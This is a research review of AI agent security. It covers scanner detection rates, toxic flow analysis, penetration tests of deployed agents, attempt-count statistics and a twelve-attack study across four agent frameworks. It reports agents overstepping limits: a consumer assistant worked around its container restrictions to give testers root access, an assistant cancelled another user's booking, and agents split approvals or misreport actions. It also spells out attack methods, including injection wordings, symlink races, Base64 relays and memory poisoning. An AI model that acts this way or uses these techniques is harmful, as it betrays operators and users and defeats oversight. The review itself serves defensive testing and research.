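Semgrep Pro found 43.3% of the 30 OpenClaw advisories for command injection, and CodeQL found 20.0%. The added rules raised these figures to 73.3% and 80.0%. For the 18 advisories on missing authorisation, the rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from 16.7% to 66.7% and CodeQL's from 0% to 83.3%. Scanners can detect missing authorisation when the program normally calls a named checking function and one handler omits it. The largest gains were on flaws that follow a regular pattern, such as path traversal and unsafe symbolic links, which let a program reach files outside its permitted folder.

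These detection rates are generous, because a scanner got credit for any finding in a file the repair changed, even an unrelated one. The agent rules also produced about 3,500 findings with each scanner on OpenClaw's current code. When the researchers checked 25 findings from each scanner, only three in each sample (12%) matched the flaw that the rule described. All six came from narrow rules. The rules that fired most often found no real flaws in the samples, so the share of real flaws across all findings could be lower than 12%.

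Zhang, Li and colleagues say general rules do poorly because they target web applications, which behave differently from agents. That may be part of the reason, but general scanners also do badly on ordinary software. In *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of real-world code, Semgrep found 17.5% of known flaws, and only 20.5% of its findings were real. The two studies count detections differently, so comparing their figures does not show how much harder agent code is to scan.

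CodeQL also had trouble with the size of OpenClaw, which has 16,433 files. Of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, 21 failed to finish within four hours each, including the query for command injection.

Agent Audit detected 40 of 42 flaws, but this result is weaker than it looks. Its developers chose the samples, and ten of the flaws were in MCP configuration, where Semgrep detected none. Agent Audit tracks data only within a single function, so it could miss a flaw in which one function reads the input and another runs it.

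In Kraishan's census, the reliability of a finding depended heavily on its type. Of 42 findings checked for each type, 39 were real for dependencies without a fixed version and 33 for servers that pass a caller's access token on to another service. For command injection, only 7 were real. A text pattern can recognise a missing version number, but it cannot tell whether a particular string ever reaches a shell. Kraishan corrects for this by multiplying:

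estimated share of servers affected = share flagged × share of checked findings that were real

The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers as open to the network without a login. Of the 42 such findings checked, 30 were real, which suggests the true rate is about 6.8%. Kraishan also cites an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers, which reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them.

A scanner's language support can matter more than its rules. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The project's static analyser caught both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not parse properly. The project's dynamic test caught all nine.

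Recognising a malicious tool is harder than finding a mistake. In one test, Cisco's scanner flagged clean cases slightly more often than tampered ones, so its warnings did not help tell them apart. It missed instructions in unfamiliar wording, and because it reads only what a server advertises, it also missed changes made only to the server's code. In *MalTool* (2026), two researchers inspected 200 ordinary tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

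### TITO, a scanner with agent-specific labels

Threat In and Threat Out (TITO) is an open-source scanner that builds a threat model from a code repository. It lists the program's assets and the data flows between them, then assigns each threat to a category. Steven Leath, who created TITO, describes it in an article with Ken Huang, who devised MAESTRO, the layered threat-modelling framework for agents. The only account of what the MAESTRO labels added therefore comes from the people who created the scanner and the framework.

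Leath and Huang (2026) report in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that the first version of TITO used STRIDE-LM, which is STRIDE with a category for an attacker's movement between systems. It would flag a database query as possible SQL injection without detecting that the query's values came from a user's message through a model's tool call. After they added MAESTRO's labels, TITO first looked for model calls, tool lists, agent loops and memory, and then analysed the threats in that context.

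The article demonstrates TITO on one unnamed agent, described as "representative", with tools for running shell commands, handling files, browsing the web, querying a database and sending notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Its most severe finding was that the agent sent its OpenAI key in a request to an external address. Programs normally send their key to OpenAI to identify themselves, and the article doesn't say whose address this was, so the request may have been legitimate.

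The agent-specific findings are more useful. TITO reported that user input went straight into the model's messages, and that the model's output went straight to the tools without a permission check. Four medium-severity findings covered other places where data crossed a trust boundary unchecked. This shows that a scanner can detect a missing authorisation step. To find an error in a step that exists but applies the wrong rule, such as an incomplete refund check, TITO would need the correct rule to compare it against.

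Leath and Huang don't report how many threats TITO found in this agent without the new labels, or how many of the nine were false alarms. They refer to "dozens" of other codebases without naming any. In their experience, every agent with access to tools has critical findings. If so, a team can't use the presence of critical findings to decide which agent to repair first. TITO can limit its output to threats that a proposed code change introduces, so a developer can at least see which threats a new tool adds.

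*CatchBench* (2026) tests whether scanners of agent permissions do better than flagging every permission. Across 1,187 agent configurations, a set of simple rules had an F1 score of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging everything. F1 combines the share of real problems found with the share of findings that are real. These scores imply that about 51% of the rules' findings were correct, compared with 43% when everything was flagged. This small advantage is uncertain because the labels for excessive permissions came from agreement between language models.

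### Toxic flow analysis

Snyk's build-log agent is dangerous because of how its tools combine. Toxic flow analysis searches for such combinations. Invariant Labs (2025), Snyk's research division, released a preview of it in its scanner mcp-scan, which reads the tools installed for assistants on a user's machine. The analysis builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could call its tools. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out, then scores the sequences that could do harm.

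An agent with 20 tools has over a million possible subsets of them (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), too many to test one by one. The labels reduce the problem to a few roles. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two toxic flows:

- **Data leak:** the agent's tools together supply all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, which are untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out.
- **Destructive:** one tool returns content that an attacker could have written, and another can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money.

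The destructive rule covers attacks that the trifecta misses, such as the planted invoice payment.

A single server seldom contains a dangerous combination of tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found that 370 had at least one tool that could serve in a data-leak attack, but only two had all three kinds of tool needed for such an attack. Scanning each server separately would therefore miss most dangerous combinations, which form when a user connects several servers to the same agent.

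The rules cause false alarms because they depend on which tools an agent has and don't account for the checks inside them. If the refund agent gained a tool for reading customers' emails, it would match the destructive rule, and adding the ownership check would not remove the warning. Without the email tool or the ownership check, the agent might get no warning, even though any customer could claim credit for a stranger's order. A single email tool that reads messages from strangers, searches private correspondence and sends replies fills every role in the data-leak rule, so almost any useful email assistant would match it.

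Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for toxic flow analysis, and Invariant Labs gives none. The consultancy Thoughtworks called it an "emerging technique" in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (November 2025) and rated it only as something to assess. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested mcp-scan and another scanner on 120 deliberately malicious servers and found both of limited effectiveness. But that experiment measured whether a scanner flagged a server or its tools as dangerous, so it provides little evidence about combinations of harmless tools.

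*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) provides the closest evidence on false alarms. It examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, by scanning them and by running them under observation. At least one method flagged 3,339 skills, but both flagged only 978. In one comparison, most of the scanner's findings were combinations that could create a route for data to leave, but the researchers observed no data leaving by those routes. Some of the routes may still be real, because a skill may contact an outside address only when it receives a particular input.

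## Penetration tests of two AI agents

Penetration testers can observe the model's decisions and the live permissions that code scanners miss. Two accounts published in 2026 show the damage testers can do with an agent's ordinary functions. In one, testers took over a consumer assistant's computing environment through its chat window. In the other, Google's security consultancy Mandiant got a company's internal assistant to copy private source code to an outside account.

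### A consumer assistant attacked through its own chat

The first product, which the testers do not name, is an assistant that handles personal, household and business tasks for the general public. Their account appears on Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms and other advisers. Much of the wording matches *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), a post by the law firm ZwillGen, so ZwillGen's team probably ran the test. (Red-teaming means testing a system by simulating an attacker.) ZwillGen first published the post in July, and the version revised in August describes patterns across several tests.

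The testers started with only the chat interface that any customer can use. Before a test, they usually settle which test accounts to use, what data they may open, what actions they must not take and when they must stop. They do not publish the limits for this product.

The agent would run any command in its container, the isolated environment where it worked. It lacked administrator rights, and some routes to the outside network were closed. It treated these restrictions as problems to solve for the user and tried one workaround after another until the testers had a remote terminal with full administrator control. The testers then found the agent's safety rules in ordinary text files that its own account could edit. After they deleted the rules, the agent helped plan attacks more readily.

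The testers had the agent search its network and container for weaknesses and write a plan for exploiting them. They collected internal credentials, service tokens and private keys. The agent could use email and calendars, and the testers also had it write a message with hidden instructions for another user's agent.

The product relied on written rules to restrain an agent that could rewrite them, and no independent control restrained the agent in the same way. The testers abused authority that belonged to the product's operator. Being allowed to ask the assistant for help does not entitle a customer to the operator's private keys.

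The testers claim somewhat more than their account supports. Some products deliberately let users run code in a disposable container, so the seriousness of gaining administrator control there depends on what the container can reach. The credentials suggest this one could reach a good deal, but the testers did not carry out the exploits in the agent's plan, so they did not demonstrate an escape to the host machine or the wider cloud account. They also write that they turned the agent into a tool for attacking other users, but they describe only a proof of concept and do not report that another customer's agent obeyed the message.

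### Mandiant's test of a repository assistant

Mandiant's report *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026) draws partly on the firm's offensive testing. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises one of the tests. The target was an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and the automated pipelines that build and release its software.

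The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository that they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them there. GitHub was on the company's list of approved domains.

Help Net Security does not give the scope of the test, the testers' starting access or the number of attempts they needed. The starting access affects who could attempt the attack. If the testers typed into a chat window that only employees can open, a real attacker would need a stolen login or an accomplice, whereas any stranger could try if the assistant can be reached through text in an outside contribution to the code.

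The control failed because it approved a whole domain, while the risk depended on the account. GitHub hosts the company's repositories on the same domain as everyone else's, so a domain rule cannot distinguish between them. EchoLeak exploited a similar weakness by relaying data through an approved Microsoft domain.

The assistant used its own permission to read the internal repositories, but it used the testers' token to write to the outside one. An audit of the company's credentials would not have found that token, and removing the assistant's own right to write to outside repositories would not have helped, because the testers' token granted that access. A stronger control would be an upload tool that accepts only company-issued credentials and a fixed list of destination accounts. It would work only if the assistant had no general command line it could use to bypass the tool.

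The testers' claim about an authorised test was true, but a thief could have made the same claim. The decision to release source code should therefore not depend on whether the model accepts it.

### What a conventional scope leaves out

The scope of a conventional penetration test lists the applications, network addresses and accounts that testers may attack, along with the dates and any forbidden techniques. Such a list can cover most of what an outsider can interact with in an online shop, but it can omit much of what determines an agent's behaviour.

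One omission is the content that the agent reads. Testers who only typed messages and read the replies would have missed two attacks described in the March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). In the first, a chatbot correctly removed a malicious script from its normal replies, but when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, the raw script loaded in a browser on the server and gave them access to other cloud resources. In the second, the testers hid instructions in an image displayed at the size of a single pixel, which the model could read but a person could not see.

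A penetration test's scope may also cover only the tester's own user account and omit the identity the agent uses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's testers found several agents that held individual people's credentials and were open to any authorised user of the internal network. The testers could often extract those credentials and use them elsewhere.

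An attacker can gain an agent's access without deceiving the model. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how the security startup Hacktron combined two vulnerabilities to take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, starting from a bug in OpenAI's community forum. The researchers then used one employee's environment for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get into the company's main internal code repository. They reached the repository in less than 72 hours, opened one harmless request to change the code and stopped. A test limited to the forum would have ended well before it revealed the agent's access.

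Uploading code to GitHub is a normal job for a repository assistant, so the scope of the test has to state which uploads the company would count as a breach.

Finally, a test covers the system as it stood on certain dates. The supplier may later replace the model, or an administrator may add a permission, without any change to the agent's code. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports research by the security firm Lasso, which found that the harness, or host program, could influence red-teaming performance as much as the model did. A test report should therefore identify both, and the team should repeat the affected tests when the model, the harness, the tools or their permissions change.

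### An adapted test, step by step

An adapted penetration test includes the conventional search for flaws in the application and adds five steps to test the agent's authority. ZwillGen, Mandiant and NVIDIA each describe parts of this method, and the refund agent is used here as an example. The team first creates test accounts and dummy secrets, since a dummy file that reaches an outside account proves that data can leak just as a real file would.

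1. **Make an inventory of tools and identities.** The team lists every tool, the credential behind it and everything that credential permits. In one engagement, Mandiant's testers simply asked the agent to list its internal tools and capabilities. The answer is a useful start, but a model can omit tools or invent them, so the team should compare it with the configuration and with the permissions recorded in each service. The refund agent's service account might also be able to change customers' bank details, even though no tool currently does so. ZwillGen often finds that an agent can do more than its product team intended.

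2. **Map the input channels.** The team lists every route by which text reaches the model and records who can write to each. For the refund agent, these could include the chat, order notes, incoming email, tool descriptions and memory, which needs tests across several sessions. Testers then place a harmless instruction with a recognisable effect in each channel. Less obvious channels also count. In an intrusion that Mandiant investigated, a developer's coding assistant recommended a software package that an attacker had poisoned. The attacker went on to spread malware across about 100 internal repositories.

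3. **Try to misuse each tool.** For every tool, the team writes down the harm it could do while working correctly, then tries to cause that harm through each channel. The refund agent might refund a stranger's order or refund one order twice. Volume belongs here too. Help Net Security describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, with no attacker involved. ZwillGen's testers also set the agent a goal, block the obvious route and watch whether it stops, asks or finds a way round. They cite a news story about an assistant that was supposed to book a gym class and cancelled another member's place on the waiting list to move its user up.

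4. **Follow the outbound paths.** Data can leave through email, web requests, file uploads, and links or images in an answer. For each approved domain, testers check whether an outsider can open an account there, and try to send dummy data to an account of their own. This check would have exposed the weakness in the repository assistant. NVIDIA recommends blocking outgoing connections unless someone has specifically allowed them.

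5. **Test human approval.** Testers check whether the approval screen shows the real amount, recipient and destination, and whether the agent can alter the call after a person approves it. ZwillGen warns that an agent may split a serious action into ordinary-looking steps or describe it too narrowly. If refunds above £200 need approval, a tester would ask for £600 and see whether the agent issues three refunds of £200.

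At every step, testers should judge success from the records of the tools and services, because an agent may report a refund it never issued, or apologise and refuse after it has already sent the money. ZwillGen also keeps the prompts, plans, tool calls and configuration changes behind each finding, so that the client can reproduce it. The team can use the same records to rerun old attacks after an update.

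### How many attempts are enough

Because an agent's response to the same injection varies, testers have to repeat each attack. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once in *n* tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of failing every time in 100 tries. A team would need 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

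When no attempt succeeds, the same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate. The team looks for the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 100 failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

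| Independent tries | Chance of seeing a 2% attack at least once | 95% upper bound if every try fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 30 | 45% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% |

A low upper bound on an attack's success rate can still leave a serious risk, because attackers can also make many attempts. Suppose 300 failed attempts put the upper bound for an email injection at 1%. If the true rate were 1% and an attacker emailed 500 employees whose assistants all read the message, five attempts would succeed on average. The chance of at least one success would be over 99%.

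Automation makes larger numbers of tries practical. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an agent built by the security firm Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in about three hours. If the refund agent had five tools and four input channels, testing each of the 20 tool-channel pairs 100 times would take 2,000 runs, or about nine hours at that speed. Testing a real agent would probably take longer, because each run can involve several tool calls and the team must reset the accounts and memory afterwards.

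The reset matters because the formula assumes that attempts are independent. If an agent remembers an earlier attempt, that attempt can make the next one more or less likely to succeed. Similarly, if a model's settings make it answer the same sentence almost identically each time, repeating that sentence tests little more than a single try would.

The bound is weaker still against adaptive attackers, who use each response to choose the next attempt. A hundred failures with prompts from a standard collection limit the success rate only for similar prompts, but an adaptive attacker can read a refusal, work out which rule caused it and try something outside the collection. The chance of success then changes from one try to the next and may rise with each failure, so there is no fixed *p* for the formula to bound.

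Dreadnode's test included two adaptive methods. Crescendo begins with harmless questions and escalates by building on the model's replies. Graph of Attacks with Pruning refines promising prompts and drops the rest. Both succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 85% for the whole test and 75% for attacks disguised in Base64, a simple text encoding. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) reports similar results from Cisco, whose attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded up to 92% of the time across eight open-weight models.

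These figures show that adaptive methods can be very effective, but a team cannot use the figures to decide how much to raise its bound. Dreadnode's goals concerned harmful and biased content, not misuse of tools, and Llama Scout dates from April 2025. Neither account compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same agent with real permissions. A team can reasonably use the 3/n bound to compare two versions of its agent under the same set of attacks. To estimate what a determined attacker could do, the team also needs testers who can change their approach, and it should report their results separately.

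### Are these flaws new?

Many practitioners see agent flaws as old problems in a new setting. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Jurgen Kutscher, who leads Mandiant's consulting business, said that "a lot of the old problems are new again". He thinks companies worry about exotic threats such as poisoned models and forget basic controls. Mandiant's March report gives an example from a threat-modelling exercise. The client's leaders feared that attackers would steal their model or tamper with its training data, but they had no model or training data of their own because their application used another company's model over the internet.

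Mandiant's test results support Kutscher. In several cases, a chatbot's order lookup was open to SQL injection, a flaw that testers looked for long before LLM agents existed. An attacker could make a tool behind another chatbot send requests on their behalf, which exposed a key to the client's service tickets. NVIDIA's testers found four recurring failures that would all be familiar to a conventional tester: missing access control, tools that run arbitrary code, unrestricted outgoing connections and secrets stored in plain text. The consultancy Milliman cites a February 2026 attack on McKinsey's internal AI platform, in which an AI agent got in through a simple SQL injection and exposed 46.5 million chat messages.

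Those who think the flaws are new point to the model's role. SecurityInfoWatch's *Straiker Report Highlights Security Risks Across Enterprise AI Agents* covers a study by Straiker, which sells security for agents. Straiker argues that firewalls and vulnerability scanners cannot identify these attacks because they examine code and network traffic, not the model's reasoning. It counted more than 1,700 successful exploits in "thousands" of attempts, and 91% of the successful attacks on productivity assistants led to silent data theft. Readers cannot calculate a success rate without the exact number of attempts, or tell from these figures how many of the exploits depended on an ordinary missing permission check.

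In the newspaper column *AI does not know what it doesn’t know*, Nageswaran discusses *Agents of Chaos*, a paper by 20 researchers who spent two weeks attacking agents that had email, memory and shell access. They documented 11 successful attacks, including the disclosure of medical records and a false governance document that gave an attacker control over several sessions. Nageswaran writes that nobody predicted these failures, which emerged from interactions between parts of the system. False content that persists in memory and the abuse of inherited access are both on the OWASP list of December 2025, though the exact sequences may well have been unforeseen. The study is better evidence for giving testers time to explore than for treating every result as a new kind of flaw.

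In one of Mandiant's tests, an application let the testers edit another person's profile by changing a user ID, a common access control fault. They saved an instruction in the profile that made the agent email them that person's private data at every login. Like the gap in Copilot's link filter, this fault could have looked minor on its own, but it became severe because the agent read the profile and could send email. Fixing the permission check would have prevented this attack, though the agent would still have obeyed instructions that reached the profile in some other way.

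This favours extending penetration tests over replacing them, and Mandiant agrees. In its March report, Mandiant describes the traditional approach to securing applications as critical but "no longer sufficient", because the data, the agent's instructions and its permitted tools now need protection too.

Even the repository assistant, which misused only legitimate permissions, has a precedent. Employees have long been able to upload company code to personal accounts on approved sites, and con artists have long talked staff into helping them. Penetration testers already imitate those con artists in social engineering tests by phoning or emailing employees under a false pretext. They can usually make only a few attempts before someone becomes suspicious and warns colleagues. If an agent has no memory of earlier sessions, testers can try the same pretext on it hundreds of times, unless someone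 monitors its conversations.

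## Twelve attacks on four agent frameworks

ZwillGen and Mandiant tested finished products, so their results do not separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the host program or each company's defences. For *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built their own small agents and ran the same twelve attacks on four frameworks. Every agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024.

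A framework is ready-made code for the host program around the model. LangChain runs a model in a loop with its tools. LangGraph arranges the work as a graph of steps, and the developer can set in code which steps may follow each step. AutoGen lets several agents exchange messages and hand tasks to each other. OpenClaw routes sessions through a gateway and has configurable rules for which tools each agent may use.

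All four frameworks can restrict tools, but a developer has to configure the restrictions. They can also label agents or sessions. As Lazer and colleagues point out, a label does not prove who sent a request.

### What counted as a successful attack

The study assumes an attacker who can give the agent instructions, influence the documents it retrieves, supply files, put text into its memory, and control or impersonate an untrusted agent. The attacker has no stolen credentials or administrator access, and has not already broken into the machine.

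The attacks cross seven trust boundaries. The model receives text across two of them, from the user and from outside content, and calls tools across a third. The agent exchanges data across the other four, with the file system, the environment that runs its commands, its memory and other agents.

An attack succeeded only if its particular unauthorised effect occurred, such as a command running or a forbidden file being opened. The researchers recorded three events separately:

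- **Attempted call:** the model asks for a tool that the task does not allow.
- **Unauthorised effect:** the call goes through and reads or changes something.
- **Disclosure:** the protected information appears in the agent's final answer.

An approval step can stop an attempted call before it takes effect, and an agent can read a secret without repeating it. Disclosure here means that the agent repeats the secret, which is a narrow definition because a secret can also leak through a log or a later tool call.

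### Prompt injection and tool chaining

In the two prompt injection experiments, the agent had to summarise a project status report. It also had a tool called `read_secret_file`, which the task did not need and which its instructions told it not to use unnecessarily. The secret file contained a canary, a unique string that shows where the file's contents end up. The researchers put the attack in the user's request in one experiment and in a retrieved document in the other. They tried four wordings:

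- an order to ignore all previous instructions;
- a separator that made the text after it look like a new task;
- a claim that the instruction came from the developer or a system update;
- an explanation that the summary would be incomplete unless the agent inspected the secret file as part of an audit.

The first three failed in every framework. The audit wording got the LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw agents to call the forbidden tool, but none of them put the canary in its answer. The AutoGen agent did not call the tool. The results were the same for direct and indirect injection.

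Only the audit wording presented the forbidden step as part of the user's own task. A filter that looked for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" would have caught an attack that failed anyway and might have missed the audit wording. Although the canary did not appear in the answers, a file's contents are in the model's input once a tool returns them, and an agent that can send messages could pass them on in its next call.

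In the tool-chaining experiment, each agent had to summarise a deployment report. The attacker instructed it to read a local secret, encode the contents and write the result into an output report. All four agents read the secret, which the researchers counted as the violation. The agents differed in how much of the remaining chain they completed.

Lazer and colleagues rightly conclude that access to individual tools does not authorise every combination of them. But in this attack the first step was already outside the task, so a rule that limited reading to the deployment report would have stopped the chain at the start. A chain is harder to control when each step is allowed and only the combination does harm. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such combined effects "aggregation bounds" and list them among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

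Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested one form of this problem. They split a protected record into fragments that each passed inspection, and another agent reassembled it. Checking the fragments one at a time let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions (86%), while checking them together let through none. The same number of permitted requests succeeded either way. The researchers constructed these fragments to isolate the mechanism. When models wrote the messages themselves, the forbidden record was reassembled in only 3 of 60 cases.

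### Time of check to time of use

The two attacks on the file system had opposite results. In the path traversal attack, the agent received a list of three files to retrieve for an audit. Two were legitimate, and the third was `../../private/customer_credentials.txt`, which leads out of the permitted folder because each `..` moves up one folder. All four agents retrieved the legitimate files, and none reached the private one. In the LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen versions, code converted each path to its full form and checked that it stayed inside the permitted folder. The OpenClaw version relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files the agent can reach. The researchers report no version without these defences, so the result does not show how often an agent would otherwise have followed the path.

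The other attack used a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. A program that opens the link gets the file it points to. The attack had three steps:

1. The agent's code checked the link, which pointed to a harmless report in the permitted folder, and approved it.
2. The link was redirected to a private file outside the folder.
3. The agent's code opened the link on the strength of the earlier approval and read the private file.

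This attack worked in all four frameworks. The flaw is called time of check to time of use (TOCTOU), because the thing a program checks can change before the program uses it. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program with administrator rights that checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. If the user replaces the file with a link between those two steps, the program becomes a confused deputy, using its own rights to change a file that the user could not change.

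The usual fix is to rely on a file descriptor rather than the file's name. GitHub's *Potential file system race condition*, the documentation for a scanner rule, recommends this. A descriptor refers to a file that the program has already opened, and it keeps referring to that file even if someone redirects the name. A program can therefore open the file first, check what it has opened, and read from the same descriptor.

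Agents lengthen the gap between the check and the use, because the two can be separate tool calls with the model's reasoning between them. In the LangGraph version of the experiment, the approval stayed in the graph's stored state until the file was read. In the AutoGen version, one agent validated the path and sent a record of its approval to another agent, which read the file.

The same problem affects data other than files. Suppose a customer opens two chats with the refund agent and claims the same order in both. Both sessions look up the order before either has refunded it, so both issue the refund. The payment service has to refuse the second refund at the moment of payment. Asking the model to check more carefully would not help, since both checks were correct when the agent made them.

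In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps in 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They judged that 56 of the tasks relied on information that could change before the agent acted on it. In the messaging tasks, the average gap between the two calls was 1.70 seconds. Combining the two tools into one cut it to 0.07 seconds. A shorter gap makes an attack harder, but MITRE warns that it does not remove the flaw.

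Lilienthal and Hong had less success with two other defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's solutions and 14% in the agent's plans. The detector used only the tools' descriptions, while the researchers also considered the request and the plan when they labelled sequences by hand.

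Little other research on agents covers this flaw. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on it. One of them reports the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent has planned its next action.

The attacker in the symbolic-link experiment needs more access than someone who sends a malicious email, because they must be able to change the link during the gap. But the attack requires no prompt injection, since the agent reads the private file while doing what its user asked. A model that is better at resisting injection would not prevent it.

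### Commands and encoded instructions

Three experiments tested whether planted text could lead an agent to run commands or create files. In the first, the agent had to summarise a directory's contents, and injected instructions told it to list and then delete the directory. The LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw agents did not follow the injected instructions. The LangChain agent did, but an approval step the researchers had configured stopped the command before it ran. Counting only deleted directories would give all four agents the same result, even though only the approval step prevented the deletion in the LangChain test.

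In the second experiment, one component decoded Base64 text and had no access to files. Its output went automatically to a second component that could create files. In LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, the second component followed the decoded instruction and created the attacker's file. In LangChain, the model made a decoding error that changed the file's name, so the researchers counted the attack as a partial success. For the defender, this was also a complete failure, because a component with file access acted on text that nobody had authorised.

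In the third experiment, a planner could only read a maintenance request, while a separate executor could run shell commands. The request was for an outbound interactive connection, and the planner wrote a command for a reverse shell, which makes a machine connect to the attacker and accept the attacker's commands. In all four frameworks, the command reached the executor, where a detector recognised and blocked it.

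The shell was simulated, so this command could not have done any damage. A vaguer request for a remote maintenance session produced an ordinary remote login command, which the shell ran. The detector recognised one dangerous type of command, but nothing verified that the person asking was entitled to remote access, so an attacker who asked in milder terms might still have got in.

### False information in memory

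The memory experiments measured whether an agent repeated a false claim. An agent can do this without exceeding its permissions, so Lazer and colleagues treat these attacks as a problem of information integrity rather than access control.

To test session memory, they inserted false claims about 12 operational subjects into the conversation history, worded as a recap, a handover note, an emergency notice or a review of an earlier incident. To test persistent memory, they built a store of 84 true and 72 false records, which was searched before the agent answered. They asked each framework 228 questions in each of three runs with different random seeds.

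| Framework | Repeated false claim, session memory | Accuracy on clean questions, session memory | Repeated false claim, persistent memory | Accuracy on clean questions, persistent memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 78.0% | 87.5% | 47.6% | 28.7% |
| LangGraph | 92.6% | 90.7% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| AutoGen | 92.8% | 90.3% | 48.3% | 31.5% |
| OpenClaw | 66.9% | 61.3% | 45.1% | 24.1% |

No framework produced the false session answers without planted claims. Once planted, the claims continued to affect answers over three successive questions. The attacks succeeded most often against LangGraph and AutoGen, even though LangGraph verified its draft answer in a second step and AutoGen had a critic. A second check by the same model offers little protection if both steps rely on the same poisoned history. OpenClaw repeated the fewest false claims, but it also answered the fewest clean questions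 correctly, so its lower figure may partly reflect poorer general performance.

For persistent memory, the search retrieved a false record in 82.3% of cases. This figure was identical for every framework because they shared the same search. Between 45.1% and 49.3% of all answers repeated the false claim. If agents repeated the claim only when the search had retrieved the false record, a retrieved record misled them about 55% to 60% of the time.

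These figures should be treated with caution. Even on clean questions, the persistent-memory agents were right only 24% to 33% of the time, far too low for a useful assistant. The researchers also report a "false poison rate" of 17.6% to 25.0% without defining it. If this is how often answers matched a false claim that nobody had planted for that question, poisoning accounts for only part of the 45% to 49%.

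The scoring also adds some uncertainty. A program counted an answer as a success if it was close enough in meaning to the false claim, but such programs can confuse a statement with its denial because the two share most of their words. The researchers also placed the false text in memory themselves, whereas an attacker on a real product must first find a way to get it there.

### Forged delegation and forged approval

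The last two experiments involved requests between agents. In the first, the attacker hid an instruction in a project summary to read a specific protected file, gave a reason for reading it and claimed an administrator's authority. An upstream agent turned this into a formal request and passed it to a second agent that could read files. The second agent read the file and put the secret it contained in its final report.

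In the protected version, code checked whether the originating agent had the right to delegate such a task. The agent did not, so the code removed the action and the file path from the request. The second agent also lost its file-reading tool, or an agent without that tool replaced it.

In the other experiment, an outsider sent a message claiming that a trusted reviewer had approved creating a file. The message included an invented request number and told the agent to skip verification. The unprotected agent created the file, even though the system had labelled the message as untrusted.

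The protected version required a separate reviewer to assess each request and did not accept an approval stated in a message. The reviewer produced a record with fixed fields for the approved action, the file name and the request number, and a coordinator checked these fields before anything ran.

In all four frameworks, both attacks succeeded against every unprotected version and failed against every protected one. The researchers wrote the checks for their own applications, using whatever each framework offered. The results therefore show that a developer can build an effective check in any of the four frameworks, but not that any framework provides one automatically.

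### The model and the number of runs

Lazer and colleagues give the number of runs only for the memory experiments. For the other ten attacks, they report one outcome per framework. The missing run counts matter most where the model made the decision. The AutoGen agent refused the audit wording but might not do so on the next attempt, for the reasons given in the section on penetration tests. The counts matter less for fixed checks, such as the one on file paths, because code of this kind gives the same answer each time.

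An earlier comparison has the same weakness. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) tested 13 attacks on five models in two frameworks, running each combination once, for 130 test cases in all. Agents built with AutoGen refused 52.3% of attacks, compared with 30.8% for those built with CrewAI, another framework for teams of agents. Nguyen and Husain attribute the difference to how the frameworks pass work between agents, but one test per combination is weak evidence for this.

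Lazer and colleagues held the model constant by using only one, but the frameworks might compare differently with another. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 test cases on six related frameworks with several models. They concluded that security depends on the combination of the model, its tools, its planning and the program that runs it.

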